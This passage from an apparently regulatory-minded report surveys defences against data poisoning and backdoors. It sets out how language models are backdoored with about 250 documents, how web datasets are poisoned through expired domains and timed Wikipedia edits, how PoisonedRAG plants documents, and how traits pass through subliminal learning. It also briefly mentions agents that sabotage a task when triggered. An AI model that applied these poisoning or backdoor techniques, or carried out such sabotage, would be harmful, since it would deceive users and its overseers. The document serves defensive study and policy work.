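Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, defend against tampering with the training data. They divide the data into separate parts, train one model on each part and combine the models' predictions by vote. Each item's content, such as the sum of an image's pixel values, determines its part. Inserting an image therefore cannot move other images to different parts, and it affects only one model.

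Suppose 160 models vote "pneumonia" and 60 vote "healthy". Each inserted X-ray can switch at most one vote, and each switched vote narrows the gap of 100 by two. The result is therefore safe against 49 insertions, but a fiftieth can produce a tie, which a fixed rule decides. Altering an existing X-ray counts as a removal and an insertion, because the altered image may go to a different part of the training data, so the vote tolerates only about 25 altered images. According to *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023), the guarantee also covers backdoors planted through training data, as long as the trigger does not work on a model trained on clean data.

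The drawback is that each model learns from very little data. Levine and Feizi split the 50,000 small photographs of the CIFAR-10 collection among 50 models. The models' vote was correct for 70.16% of test images, and for half of the test images it was guaranteed to stay correct if up to nine training images were added or removed. With 250 models, accuracy fell to 55.65% and the number of tolerated changes fell to five, because models trained on about 200 images each were so inaccurate that their votes were split. Handwritten digits are easier to learn, and with 3,000 models trained on them, accuracy was 93.36% and the method tolerated 509 changes.

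The guarantee is much stronger if the attacker can change only the labels. Every model can then learn general features from all the images, without their labels, and use its own part of the data only for the labels. On CIFAR-10, this raised accuracy to 89.02% and the number of tolerated wrong labels to 392. A provider that can vouch for its images but not for the contractor who labelled them can therefore prove a much stronger guarantee than one that can vouch for neither.

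Later work has improved the certificates by using each item to train several models in a controlled way. Further gains may be limited. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) argues that, if its conjecture is true, partition voting with the most data-efficient learning method is within a constant factor of the best possible defence.

The certificate gives the number of poisoned items a provider's system can tolerate, but not the number it has. Provenance records can help the provider work that out. If an untrusted clinic supplied 40 X-rays, the vote of 160 to 60 is safe whatever the clinic did to them, but a clinic that supplied 4,000 could overturn it. Small numbers of poisoned items can matter even for large models, since researchers have used about 250 documents to plant backdoors in language models.

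### How far certificates reach for large models

Smoothing does not carry over easily to language models, because a word such as "lung" cannot be changed by a small amount the way a pixel's brightness can. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) therefore calls the usual noise ill-defined for text. Researchers can alter characters or words at random instead, but the resulting guarantees need further assumptions. SmoothLLM, the first formal certificate against jailbreaks, assumes that an attack stops working once a certain number of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) replaces this with an assumption about how likely the attack is to survive, and derives its bounds partly from data. This is more realistic, but it partly defeats the purpose of a certificate, which is to avoid guessing how attackers will behave.

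The other obstacle is the amount of computation required. If a model takes two seconds to answer, processing 100,000 noisy copies of one input takes more than two days. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) considers the standard procedure impractical for large models that process both images and text, and studies how much of the guarantee remains with fewer samples. Partition voting would be even harder to scale, since a developer would have to train dozens or hundreds of language models, each on a fraction of the text.

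As of March 2026, certificates still worked best for single components, such as the part of a model that processes images. *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a continuing challenge in certifying a whole system, including how it follows instructions and generates text. A provider might certify how a medical chatbot encodes an X-ray but not the advice it then writes, and buyers could easily miss this distinction. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, warn that users' expectations of "guaranteed" robustness can create a security risk.

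### Backdoors that no inspector can find

Both certificates assume that whoever trained the model was honest. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) drop this assumption in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*. In their example, a bank pays a company to train a model that approves loans. The model does well on the bank's test data, but the company has kept a secret key. With the key, it can find a tiny change to any application that guarantees approval, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount. It can sell this service to applicants.

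One way to build such a backdoor uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The company adds a checker that treats part of each application as a possible signature and overrides the model's decision if the signature is valid. Ordinary applications almost never contain a valid signature. The method works for any model, and a bank that can only submit applications cannot feasibly find even one on which the altered model behaves differently from the original. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. An inspector who reads the model's parameters might notice the checker but still could not trigger it.

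Goldwasser and colleagues also constructed a backdoor that remains hidden from an inspector who has all the parameters and the training data. It works for certain simple networks whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company follows the agreed training procedure on the agreed data, but draws these numbers from a distribution with a secret pattern. Adding the key to an application then reverses the model's decision. Distinguishing these numbers from ones drawn as agreed would require solving problems that cryptographers believe no efficient algorithm can solve. Even perfect data records would not reveal the backdoor, because the company tampers only with the random number generator.

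*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that this stronger result covers only networks with a single layer of random weights from a known distribution, whereas pre-trained models have many layers and no such known distribution. Other researchers have extended the result to language models, but only with a cryptographic technique that remains impractical. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), however, drops the assumption that the inspector has limited computing power.

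An attacker who can only poison data seems to be in a weaker position. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. If ordinary training can teach the model the rule that determines which inputs are triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can learn it the same way. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it. Experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters agreed with this. When the rule depended on a single secret position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction succeeded together, and when it depended on a cryptographically hard key, both did no better than chance.

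The proof in Kaneko's preprint is less reassuring than it sounds, because it covers reconstructing a backdoor's trigger rule from labelled examples of the trigger, not discovering that a backdoor exists. A hospital that has never seen the trigger, such as a mark in the corner of an X-ray, has no labelled examples to use.

### Removing a backdoor without finding it

In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) responded to the 2022 result by showing that a user can sometimes remove a backdoor without detecting it. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you can't see and does no harm if there are none.

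The idea comes from a method for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers gives wrong answers for a random 15% of inputs. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u and then add the results. The user repeats this with new random numbers and takes the most frequent answer. An error in the program's answer for x and y no longer matters, because the user never asks it to add them directly.

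A similar method works for a model that predicts, say, a suitable loan amount, if the correct amount is close to a linear function of the applicant's data. The bank queries the model at random points on a straight line through the suspicious application, rather than at the application itself. It calculates the answer from those points and takes the median of several attempts. The company cannot have corrupted many of these points, or the model would have failed the bank's accuracy test.

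The proofs require the correct answers to follow a simple pattern, such as a linear or polynomial function, and the inputs to have a known distribution. The basic linear method also magnifies small errors. To get within €1,000 of the right amount for an applicant described by 100 numbers, it needs a model that is usually accurate to within 50 cents. Nobody has shown that diagnoses from X-rays follow such a pattern. Goldwasser and colleagues call their results preliminary evidence that the approach could work in practice.

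Randomised smoothing is no substitute, because it relies on the model's outputs at points close to the suspicious input. A dishonest trainer can corrupt the outputs throughout that neighbourhood without noticeably lowering the model's overall accuracy, and the certificate would then be valid but guarantee the wrong answer.

These results make it unwise to require providers to show that a model has no backdoors. An honest provider could not show this by handing over the model, because a dishonest one could hand over a backdoored model that looks the same. The strongest proofs do not yet cover large commercial models in a practical form, but that limitation does not give providers a way to prove that a backdoor is absent. Article 15 avoids the problem by requiring measures against model poisoning rather than proof that none has occurred.

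A regulator could more usefully ask who controlled the training. In 2022, Goldwasser and colleagues suggested that the trainer prove it ran the agreed algorithm, with random numbers that the customer supplied or that several parties generated together. This takes much more computing than the training alone, and it does not help a customer who relies on the trainer to choose the algorithm. Further training by the customer is not a dependable remedy either, because Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting parameters, leaves it unchanged.

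### Whether robustness costs accuracy

Smoothing lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and this may be true of every defence. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) proved in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* that there is a trade-off between robustness and accuracy in a simple setting.

*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) gives an example with one strong clue, which points to the right answer 90% of the time, and many weak ones. Suppose there are 10,000 weak clues. Each averages +0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other, with random variation ten times as large, so each is right only about 54% of the time. Their average, however, is almost always right. A model that uses this average is nearly perfect until an attacker shifts every weak clue by 0.2 in the wrong direction, which makes the model nearly always wrong. A model that uses only the strong clue, which is either +1 or −1, is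 right 90% of the time with or without the attack, because a shift of 0.2 cannot change the clue's sign.

*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) proves that a classifier can be both perfectly accurate and perfectly robust if the classes are far enough apart. For example, if every pneumonia X-ray differs from every healthy one by at least twice the attacker's maximum change, a classifier can assign each image to the nearer class, and no permitted change can move an image past the halfway point.

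The two theorems are compatible because the classes overlap in the first example and are separate in the second. Which one applies depends on the task. Photographs of cats and lorries are probably far apart, whereas an early pneumonia may look almost exactly like a healthy lung. The second theorem proves that a good classifier exists, but not that a developer can find it by training on a limited number of examples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* places the difficulty in this training step and emphasizes the amount of training data.

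In practice, making a model more robust often makes it less accurate. *A.I. Robustness* (2022), a survey, reports that several studies found a significant trade-off between the two. More data may not remove it, because *Implementing Responsible AI* (2023) concludes that defending against attacks can raise accuracy when the training set is small but probably lowers it when the set is large. Some of the lost accuracy may not be worth keeping, though. If a model recognises pneumonia by a hospital's stamp, training it to ignore the stamp lowers its score on that hospital's images but improves it elsewhere. *Trustworthy AI Suffers from Invariance Conflicts and Causality is The Solution* (2026) recommends relying on features that cause the outcome rather than on such shortcuts. This helps when conditions change, but not when the genuine signs of disease are themselves faint and easy to alter.

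When a law requires both accuracy and robustness, it matters why the two conflict. If a system loses accuracy because it had too few training examples, a regulator can reasonably ask the provider for more data or a better training method. If the classes really overlap, the provider has to choose between accuracy and robustness, and the regulator can only judge whether the choice suits the system's purpose. A hospital whose X-rays come directly from its own scanner might reasonably prefer accuracy, while a lender whose applicants fill in the forms themselves has more reason to give up some accuracy for robustness.

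A regulator should insist that the reported accuracy and certified radius come from the same version of the system. Otherwise, a provider could use the ImageNet results to truthfully advertise 67% accuracy and certificates up to a radius of 3.0, although no single model in the table offers both.

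## What experiments show about deliberate manipulation of data

A certificate for poisoned training data gives the number of bad items a system can tolerate, while experiments can show how many an attacker needs. Researchers who poison a model themselves know what they added and can measure its effect, but an auditor of a finished product usually can't. However, the researchers choose the model, the trigger and the measure of success, so their results may not hold for a commercial system.

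### A backdoor from 250 documents

Earlier studies of language models assumed that an attacker controls a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%. On this assumption, larger models would be harder to poison because they train on more data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples* by training 72 language models from scratch. The models had 600 million to 13 billion parameters and trained on 6 to 260 billion tokens (words or fragments of words).

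The backdoor made a model write gibberish whenever the prompt contained a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document consisted of ordinary text, the trigger and a run of random tokens. The researchers scattered 100, 250 or 500 of these documents through the training data and trained each version three times. They then had the models continue 300 passages with and without the trigger and compared the continuations' perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, because the text was then noticeably worse.

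The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked on every model with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. The largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the attack. A likely reason is that larger models learn more from each example.

Souly and colleagues then varied one feature at a time to find out which mattered. To save computing, they resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from a copy saved halfway through its training. They also used a different backdoor, which made the model switch from English to German. The share of poisoned examples ranged from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success depended almost entirely on how many of them the model had seen. The main exception was that the attack needed more poisoned examples when many of them were in the same batch, the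 group of examples from which a model learns in one step. This may be because the model took fewer separate steps on poisoned data. A real attacker could rarely concentrate poisoned examples in this way.

Fine-tuning showed the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service to switch languages. With 50 to 90 poisoned examples, the attack succeeded more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000 or 100,000 examples.

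These backdoors were hard to notice. One Llama model, fine-tuned on 1,000 examples of which 100 were poisoned, complied with 96% of harmful requests that contained the trigger and refused all those that did not. On 100 easy science questions, the original model scored 95%, a version fine-tuned without poison scored 50%, and the poisoned version scored 75%, so a buyer who compared the two fine-tuned models on such a test would have picked the one with the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the poisoned version outscored the other fine-tuned version because its training set was more varied.

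### Why a percentage is the wrong limit

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contain 420,000 tokens. That is 0.00016% of the largest corpus, which has 260 billion tokens, and 0.0035% of the 12 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues consider the best amount for their smallest model. The same attack therefore makes up a share 22 times as large in the smaller dataset.

If a technical standard allowed at most 0.001% of a model's training tokens to come from unverified sources, the largest model's training data could include 2.6 million such tokens, or about 1,550 poisoned documents. That is six times as many as the attack needs. The limit for the smallest model would be 71 documents, and the attack failed even with 100, so the standard would protect the smallest model but not the largest.

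Spot checks are unlikely to catch a small number of poisoned documents in a large corpus. If 250 of 100 million documents are poisoned, a reviewer who reads 10,000 at random has a 2.5% chance of finding even one.

A fixed number would not work as a legal limit either. The researchers tested nothing between 100 and 250 documents, and the number needed depends on how the developer trains the model. When they changed GPT-3.5 Turbo's learning rate, which controls how strongly each example changes the model, the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success ranged from 20 to 90. A regulator would do better to ask who could have added a few hundred documents without anyone checking them.

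### What the 250 documents do not settle

Gibberish output is easy to measure but of limited use to an attacker. The fine-tuning runs unlocked harmful answers, but the models trained from scratch learned only to write gibberish. An attacker might prefer an AI agent that sabotages its task in certain circumstances, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more documents. Their largest model is also small by commercial standards. The number of documents required stayed flat across a twentyfold range of model sizes, so a sudden jump just above that range is unlikely, but this is weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger.

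The biggest uncertainty is whether a backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw language model into a product. Continued training on clean text slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor. The researchers also simulated safety training by teaching poisoned models to answer German questions in English. About 100 of these training examples cut the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo to below 30%, and the full set of 2,000 cut it almost to zero on Pythia.

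This result is encouraging about backdoors that unlock behaviour a developer already trains against, such as answering harmful requests. It is less encouraging about backdoors that unlock behaviour the developer has not thought of, because the training in this experiment targeted the same behaviour that the backdoor unlocked. Earlier studies that Souly and colleagues cite also had mixed results. In one, a gibberish backdoor survived later training, while backdoors that unlocked harmful answers mostly did not. In another, backdoors were more likely to survive in larger models. Nobody in these experiments poisoned a model from outside and then carried the backdoor through to a finished product.

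### Whether an outsider can get data in

Souly and colleagues could add poisoned documents directly to their own training data, but an outsider has to find a way to insert them. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) examined ten popular datasets and found two ways an outsider could insert poisoned data.

Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, and each user downloads the pictures. A picture may therefore have changed since the maintainer of the list looked at it. An attacker can exploit this by buying expired domain names, because whoever owns a domain decides what appears at its addresses. In LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million images, 0.71% of the images were on expired domains. For less than $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled at least 0.01% of any of the ten datasets studied, or about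 40,000 images in LAION-400M.

Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains from each dataset and logged the requests without serving any images. Over six months, they counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Even on the day COYO-700M was released, an attacker could have bought control of 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because some domains had expired while the list was being collected, which took nearly a year.

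To test this attack, the researchers replaced 1,000 images (0.00025% of the total) in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The model misclassified a chosen picture in 60% of cases. In a second test, the attack got a harmless picture classified as unsafe for work in more than 90% of cases. The often-quoted figure of $60 understates the cost of this attack. The buyer cannot change the captions and so needs images whose captions already suit the attack. The researchers budgeted $1,000 for these, which many people could still afford.

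A second way to insert false data is to edit Wikipedia, which developers usually download as a periodic snapshot. Volunteers undo most vandalism quickly, but a false edit stays in the snapshot permanently if they haven't undone it by the time the snapshot is taken. Carlini and colleagues found that this timing was predictable to within about half an hour. They estimated that an attacker could get false edits to 6.5% of English articles into a snapshot. In 35 other languages, the estimates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%.

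Carlini and colleagues made no false edits themselves, so they based their estimates on records of past edits. They expect account blocks and limits on editing rate to keep a real attacker well below these estimates. But English Wikipedia has millions of articles, so even a thousandth of the estimated share would be more than 250 articles. They also searched two of the image datasets for signs that someone had already used expired domains in this way and found none.

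Their paper is also relevant to interpreting Article 10 of the AI Act, which requires data to be as free of errors as possible. They note that large models tolerate a great deal of random error, but a tiny amount of deliberately chosen error can cause a specific mistake. A dataset can therefore meet a strict error-rate target and still contain enough poisoned data for an attack.

### Medical misinformation that benchmarks missed

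False statements in the training data can affect anyone who asks about the subject, whereas a backdoor affects only users who type its trigger. Alber, Yang and colleagues planted false medical information in a popular training dataset in an experiment published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, according to a summary from a US health agency (AHRQ PSNet, *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, 2025).

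Experiments have changed models' behavior by replacing or adding very little data. In one described in the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, misinformation made up 0.001% of the data, and harmful answers to prompts designed to provoke them increased by 4.8%. The models' scores on standard language benchmarks did not change. This effect is much weaker than that of a backdoor that works nearly every time, but it needs no trigger or further action by the attacker.

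A benchmark scores a model on a fixed list of questions, and the total can hide errors confined to a few subjects. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 medical questions correctly, including four of the five about a particular drug. If someone then plants false claims about the drug and the model gets all five wrong, its score falls from 80% to 79.6%. A drop this small is unlikely to prompt an investigation, although every patient who asks about the drug may get dangerous advice. A provider declaring its system's accuracy under the AI Act could truthfully report 79.6%.

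An attacker with access to a finished model can manipulate it without touching the training data. In *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks*, researchers inserted false biomedical facts into a model by changing 1.1% of its weights. They confirmed this with 1,025 facts, and the model performed as well as before on other biomedical tasks. To detect such a change, a hospital that downloads the model would have to compare the file with a trusted original, because even a perfect record of the training data would not show it.

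Alber and colleagues also built a filter that checks a model's answers against a biomedical knowledge graph, a database of known relations between things such as drugs and diseases. It caught 91.9% of harmful answers, and about four in five of the answers it flagged were harmful.

The second figure depends on how common harmful answers are. If the test contained equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, the filter would have caught 92 of every 100 harmful ones and wrongly flagged about 21 of every 100 harmless ones. In a hospital where one answer in 100 is harmful, a filter with the same error rates would flag almost 2,100 harmless answers for every 92 harmful ones it caught, and doctors would soon ignore it. A regulator should therefore ask for the share of harmless answers that the filter flags, which does not depend on how common harmful answers are.

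### Poisoned documents that a model looks up

Retrieval-augmented generation is an easier target because an attacker only needs to add text to the document store, without touching the training data. In *PoisonedRAG*, Zou, Geng and colleagues (2024) chose questions in advance and the false answer they wanted for each, such as "Tim Cook" for "Who is the CEO of OpenAI?"

A planted text works only if the search component ranks it among the most relevant documents for the question and it leads the language model to give the false answer. These conditions can conflict, since a text that merely repeats the question is easy to find but does not change the model's answer. Zou and colleagues therefore wrote each text in two parts, one for each condition.

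In one study, researchers planted five texts per question in a store of 2,681,468 documents. The system gave the attacker's answer to 97% of the questions, although the attacker could neither see the existing documents nor query the search component or the language model. Five existing attacks, run for comparison, each succeeded on less than 70% of the questions. The experiments covered eight language models and three collections of questions. *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) later reported better results than existing attacks while planting only one text per question.

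Here, too, a percentage limit on manipulated documents would be useless, because five documents are 0.0002% of the store. A large store offers little protection, since a model reads only the handful of documents that the search returns.

The attack works only for questions the attacker has prepared for, and only if the attacker can add documents to the store. Anyone can try this on a store that collects pages from the web, but an attacker targeting a hospital's own guidelines has to be an insider or break in, so the hospital can greatly reduce the risk by controlling who may add or change them. The hospital can also repair the damage by deleting the false document, whereas a falsehood learned in training stays in the model.

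Zou and colleagues tried several defences. One rewords the user's question so that planted texts match it less closely. Another looks for texts with unusually high perplexity, because some attacks produce odd strings of words. Neither was sufficient, and perplexity was a weak signal because the planted texts were meaningful sentences. *RevPRAG* (2024) instead proposes examining a model's internal activity while it answers.

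### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that such text can pass on a trait it never mentions, an effect they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) repeats the experiment. The researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it loves cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They discard every answer that contains anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tune a second model, the student, on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student names cats more often than it did before fine-tuning.

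Nief and colleagues conclude that this effect is an unstable way to pass on behaviour. They used LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small add-on. With wolves as the favourite animal, the share of a student's answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to 50.4% for a medium-sized add-on, but only to 10.3% for the largest. Across their experiments, the effect disappeared when they trained all the parameters, and nearly disappeared when they removed the standard instruction that had preceded every training example.

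That conclusion is only partly reassuring, because many developers use LoRA and keep the standard instruction. Later work has also extended the effect from animals to behaviour that matters more for security. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a student trained only on number sequences acquired a backdoor that made it answer in French after a female name. This took 90,000 sequences when the student could learn from the probabilities the teacher assigned to its 32 likeliest next tokens. When the student saw only the numbers, as a buyer of a dataset would, the researchers used 4.5 million sequences. Both runs used LoRA, so the result does not contradict the finding that full training removes the effect.

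A content filter cannot solve the problem because the data does not contain the words it looks for. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), researchers replaced every number in the teacher's sequences with a random draw from the numbers the teacher tended to begin with. Between 40% and 92% of the effect remained, so a large part of the signal lies in how often each number appears. A reviewer who reads the sequences one at a time would see nothing wrong. The models were very small, with 160 million parameters.

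Ordinary sentences can also pass a trait from one model to another. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), researchers trained student models on paraphrases written by a teacher model with a favourite animal, after filtering out anything related to that animal. The preference passed on strongly for two of the five animals, weakly for two and not significantly for one. The study used only GPT-4.1 nano, as both teacher and student, and nobody has shown that dangerous traits pass through ordinary text in the same way.

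Asking the student about its preferences may not reveal the change. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) tested 56 students that had learned from numbers alone, and in 53 of them the internal representation of unrelated images moved towards the teacher's trait. This happened even when the teacher had been told to hate the trait. A student whose teacher hated crimson named it as its favourite colour in only 3% of answers, compared with 65% when the teacher loved it.

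The record of a synthetic dataset should therefore name the model that generated it and the instructions that model received, because inspecting the data cannot replace this information.

### Manipulated inputs and testers who adapt

Attackers can also manipulate the inputs to a finished system. For adversarial examples, researchers usually report the model's accuracy after an attacker has altered each test input within a stated limit, such as one brightness step per pixel. For prompt injection, they report the share of attempts in which the model follows the planted instruction. Both figures should be reported with the number of tries. If an injection works in 2% of attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker with 50 tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

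According to the review *Embracing Large Language Models for Medical Applications, Part II*, prompt injection is often a more pressing concern than data poisoning for tools that retrieve documents or act as agents. The trade journal article *Medical LLMs Exposed to Prompt Injection Risks* describes a simulation in which injected prompts led commercial medical models to give unsafe recommendations. Both small and flagship models were vulnerable.

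How a defence is tested matters as much as the choice of metric. A fixed test runs a list of known attacks. In an adaptive test, the tester studies the defence and designs an attack to get around it, as a real attacker would. Defences often pass fixed tests but fail adaptive ones, as Cohen and colleagues noted of image classifiers.

Zou and colleagues report in PoisonedRAG that earlier detectors reliably found injected instructions in text, with few false alarms. Their own attack plants false statements and contains no instructions, so these detectors have nothing to find. The detectors' good scores were correct for the attacks tested, but they did not measure how much effort an attacker would need to evade detection.

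Adaptive tests are harder to write into a rule than a fixed list of attacks. Two laboratories that run the same list should get the same result, but the result of an adaptive test depends on the testers' skill, time and access. If they fail to break a system, it may be secure, or they may have missed an attack that works. A regulator could still require the provider to report who tested the system, how long they had and whether they knew how the defence worked.

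### How well the tested defences perform

The table lists the defences for which researchers have published figures. The figures are not directly comparable because they measure different things, and the Wikipedia figure is an estimate from past edits.

| Defence | What it caught or prevented | False alarms or cost |
|---|---|---|
| Exact hashes of images (Carlini and colleagues) | Any change made after the maintainer computed the hash | Rejected 62% of the images still online |
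| Holding Wikipedia snapshots for a day (Carlini and colleagues) | Editors would undo 90% of malicious edits in time, compared with 50% in five minutes | A day's delay |
| Knowledge-graph filter on answers (*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*) | 91.9% of harmful answers | About one flag in five was wrong |
| Training against the backdoor's behaviour (Souly and colleagues) | Attack success fell below 30% on one model and almost to zero on another | Not reported |
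| Filtering a teacher's paraphrases (*You Didn't Have to Say It like That*) | Failed for two of five traits, which still passed on strongly | Not reported |

A hash is a short code computed from a file, and changing the file in any way changes the code. If the maintainer of an image list publishes the hash of every image, users can discard images that no longer match. This stops the attack through expired domains, but it also discards images that someone has merely resized or saved in another format. Of 3.3 million images in a dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, and only 1.1 million matched their original hash.

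Perceptual hashes, which ignore small changes, would keep more of the images. Carlini and colleagues reject them as a defence because an attacker can craft a poisoned image with the same hash as the original.

Hashes also help only people who check them. Six of the ten datasets added hashes after Carlini and colleagues warned their maintainers. Two older face datasets already had hashes, but of the six most popular download programs for each, only one checked them. An inspector who finds hashes in a provider's documentation should therefore ask to see the log of rejected files.

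The same limit applies to provenance checks in general. A hash or signature can confirm that a file is the one the supplier sent, but not that the supplier was honest. None of the experiments described here measured how often provenance records stop an attack. The records are more useful after an attack, for tracing which data came from a bad source.

Trigger search tries to reconstruct the input that sets off a backdoor. Trying every possibility is impractical, since a three-word trigger from a 50,000-word vocabulary has 125 trillion possible forms. Search methods therefore use the model's internal calculations to look for promising words or suspicious neurons, but the cryptographic results prove that no efficient search exists for some backdoors. Souly and colleagues list several search methods but did not try them on their poisoned models, so their study gives no detection or false-alarm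 rate for backdoors that enter during training from scratch. A provider that cites a search that found no trigger as evidence that its model has no backdoor should be able to show how many planted backdoors the same search found in models of similar size.

A developer can retrain a model without knowing the trigger. When Souly and colleagues placed all the poisoned examples at the start of Llama's fine-tuning and followed them with 100,000 clean ones, the attack's success fell almost to zero. But a developer who did not know the trigger could not have measured this fall, and so could not have told when to stop. Retraining from scratch without the suspect documents avoids this problem, but it costs as much as the original training and works only if the developer's records show which documents to leave out.

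## What audits of datasets and deployed systems show about poor data quality

Most bad data involve no attacker. Contractors mislabel images, developers test models on examples from their training data, and hospitals buy software built with data from other hospitals' patients. Auditors study these faults in existing datasets and deployed products. Their findings reflect real conditions better than laboratory experiments do, but the cause of a failure is harder to identify because several things usually differ at once.

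### Wrong labels in test sets

In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) looked for wrong labels in ten datasets commonly used to compare models. They had a model classify each test example and flagged those where its prediction most strongly contradicted the label. Five paid online workers then checked each flagged example, or a sample of the flagged examples in the two largest datasets. A label counted as wrong if fewer than three of the five agreed with it.

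On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. The rate ranged from 0.15% for a set of handwritten digits to 10.12% for a collection of sketches, and it was 5.83% for ImageNet. These are minimum figures because the workers checked only the labels that the model had flagged. When experts checked a sample of the unflagged ImageNet photographs, they judged 16% of those mislabelled too, which would bring the total to about 20%. However, more than half of that 16% fit two categories. If a photograph of a computer on a desk is labelled "desk", for example, whether the label is wrong is partly a matter of definition.

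Wrong test labels can make a worse system look better. Suppose 50 of 1,000 test X-rays have the wrong label. One system diagnoses 950 patients correctly, including those 50, but scores 90% because its correct diagnoses of those 50 count as errors. Another diagnoses only 900 patients correctly but scores 95% because it repeats the labeller's mistake on all 50, perhaps because the same contractor labelled its training data.

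Even a few labelling errors can distort a system's measured detection rate when a disease is rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and a system finds 40 of them without any false alarms. If the labeller wrongly marked ten healthy patients as having pneumonia, the system appears to find 40 of 60 cases. Only 1% of the labels are wrong, but the measured detection rate falls from 80% to 67%.

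Northcutt and colleagues found that correcting the labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 ImageNet models. The ranking changed much more when they compared the models only on mislabelled images with a clear right answer. NASNet, a large model, fell from first on the original labels to 29th on the corrected ones, while the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. If such images made up about 9% of the test set instead of 2.9%, ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50.

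A plausible explanation is that larger models learn the labellers' habits along with the content of the images. Northcutt and colleagues did not establish whether this happens during training, when developers choose between versions, or for some other reason. Their method may also have contributed to the reversal, because it favours models that resemble the ResNet-50 used to flag the images. An image entered this comparison only if the workers preferred an alternative label that the ResNet-50 had helped propose. The study is therefore stronger evidence that test labels are wrong than that small models are better.

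A provider could find such errors by having experts relabel a random sample of its test set without seeing the original labels. The experts who checked ImageNet took an average of 67 seconds per image, so one person could check 1,000 photographs in about 19 hours. X-rays would probably take longer.

### Benchmarks that experts had already checked

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming problems from open-source projects. A model must change a program's code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI published the set in 2024 after three engineers had reviewed every candidate problem. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a second audit, which covered 138 problems that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem.

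At least 59.4% of the 138 problems had serious flaws. In 35.5%, the tests required details that a correct solution did not need, such as a particular function name that the problem description never mentioned. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features the description did not specify.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because a model kept failing them. It corresponds to 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark's 500. A model that solved every other problem and none of these would score about 84%. The best published score had risen from 74.9% to 80.9% in the previous six months, so there was little room left for real progress.

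Models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one case, its written reasoning mentioned an option that the tests required but the description did not, which it apparently knew from the software's release notes. OpenAI then used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. For some problems, each of the three could reproduce the original solution or details of the problem's text. The audit did not measure the net effect of the flawed tests, which lowered scores, and the leaked answers, which raised them.

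OpenAI stopped reporting scores on this benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead. A later OpenAI audit found serious flaws in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public problems, according to the news aggregator NeuronFeed.

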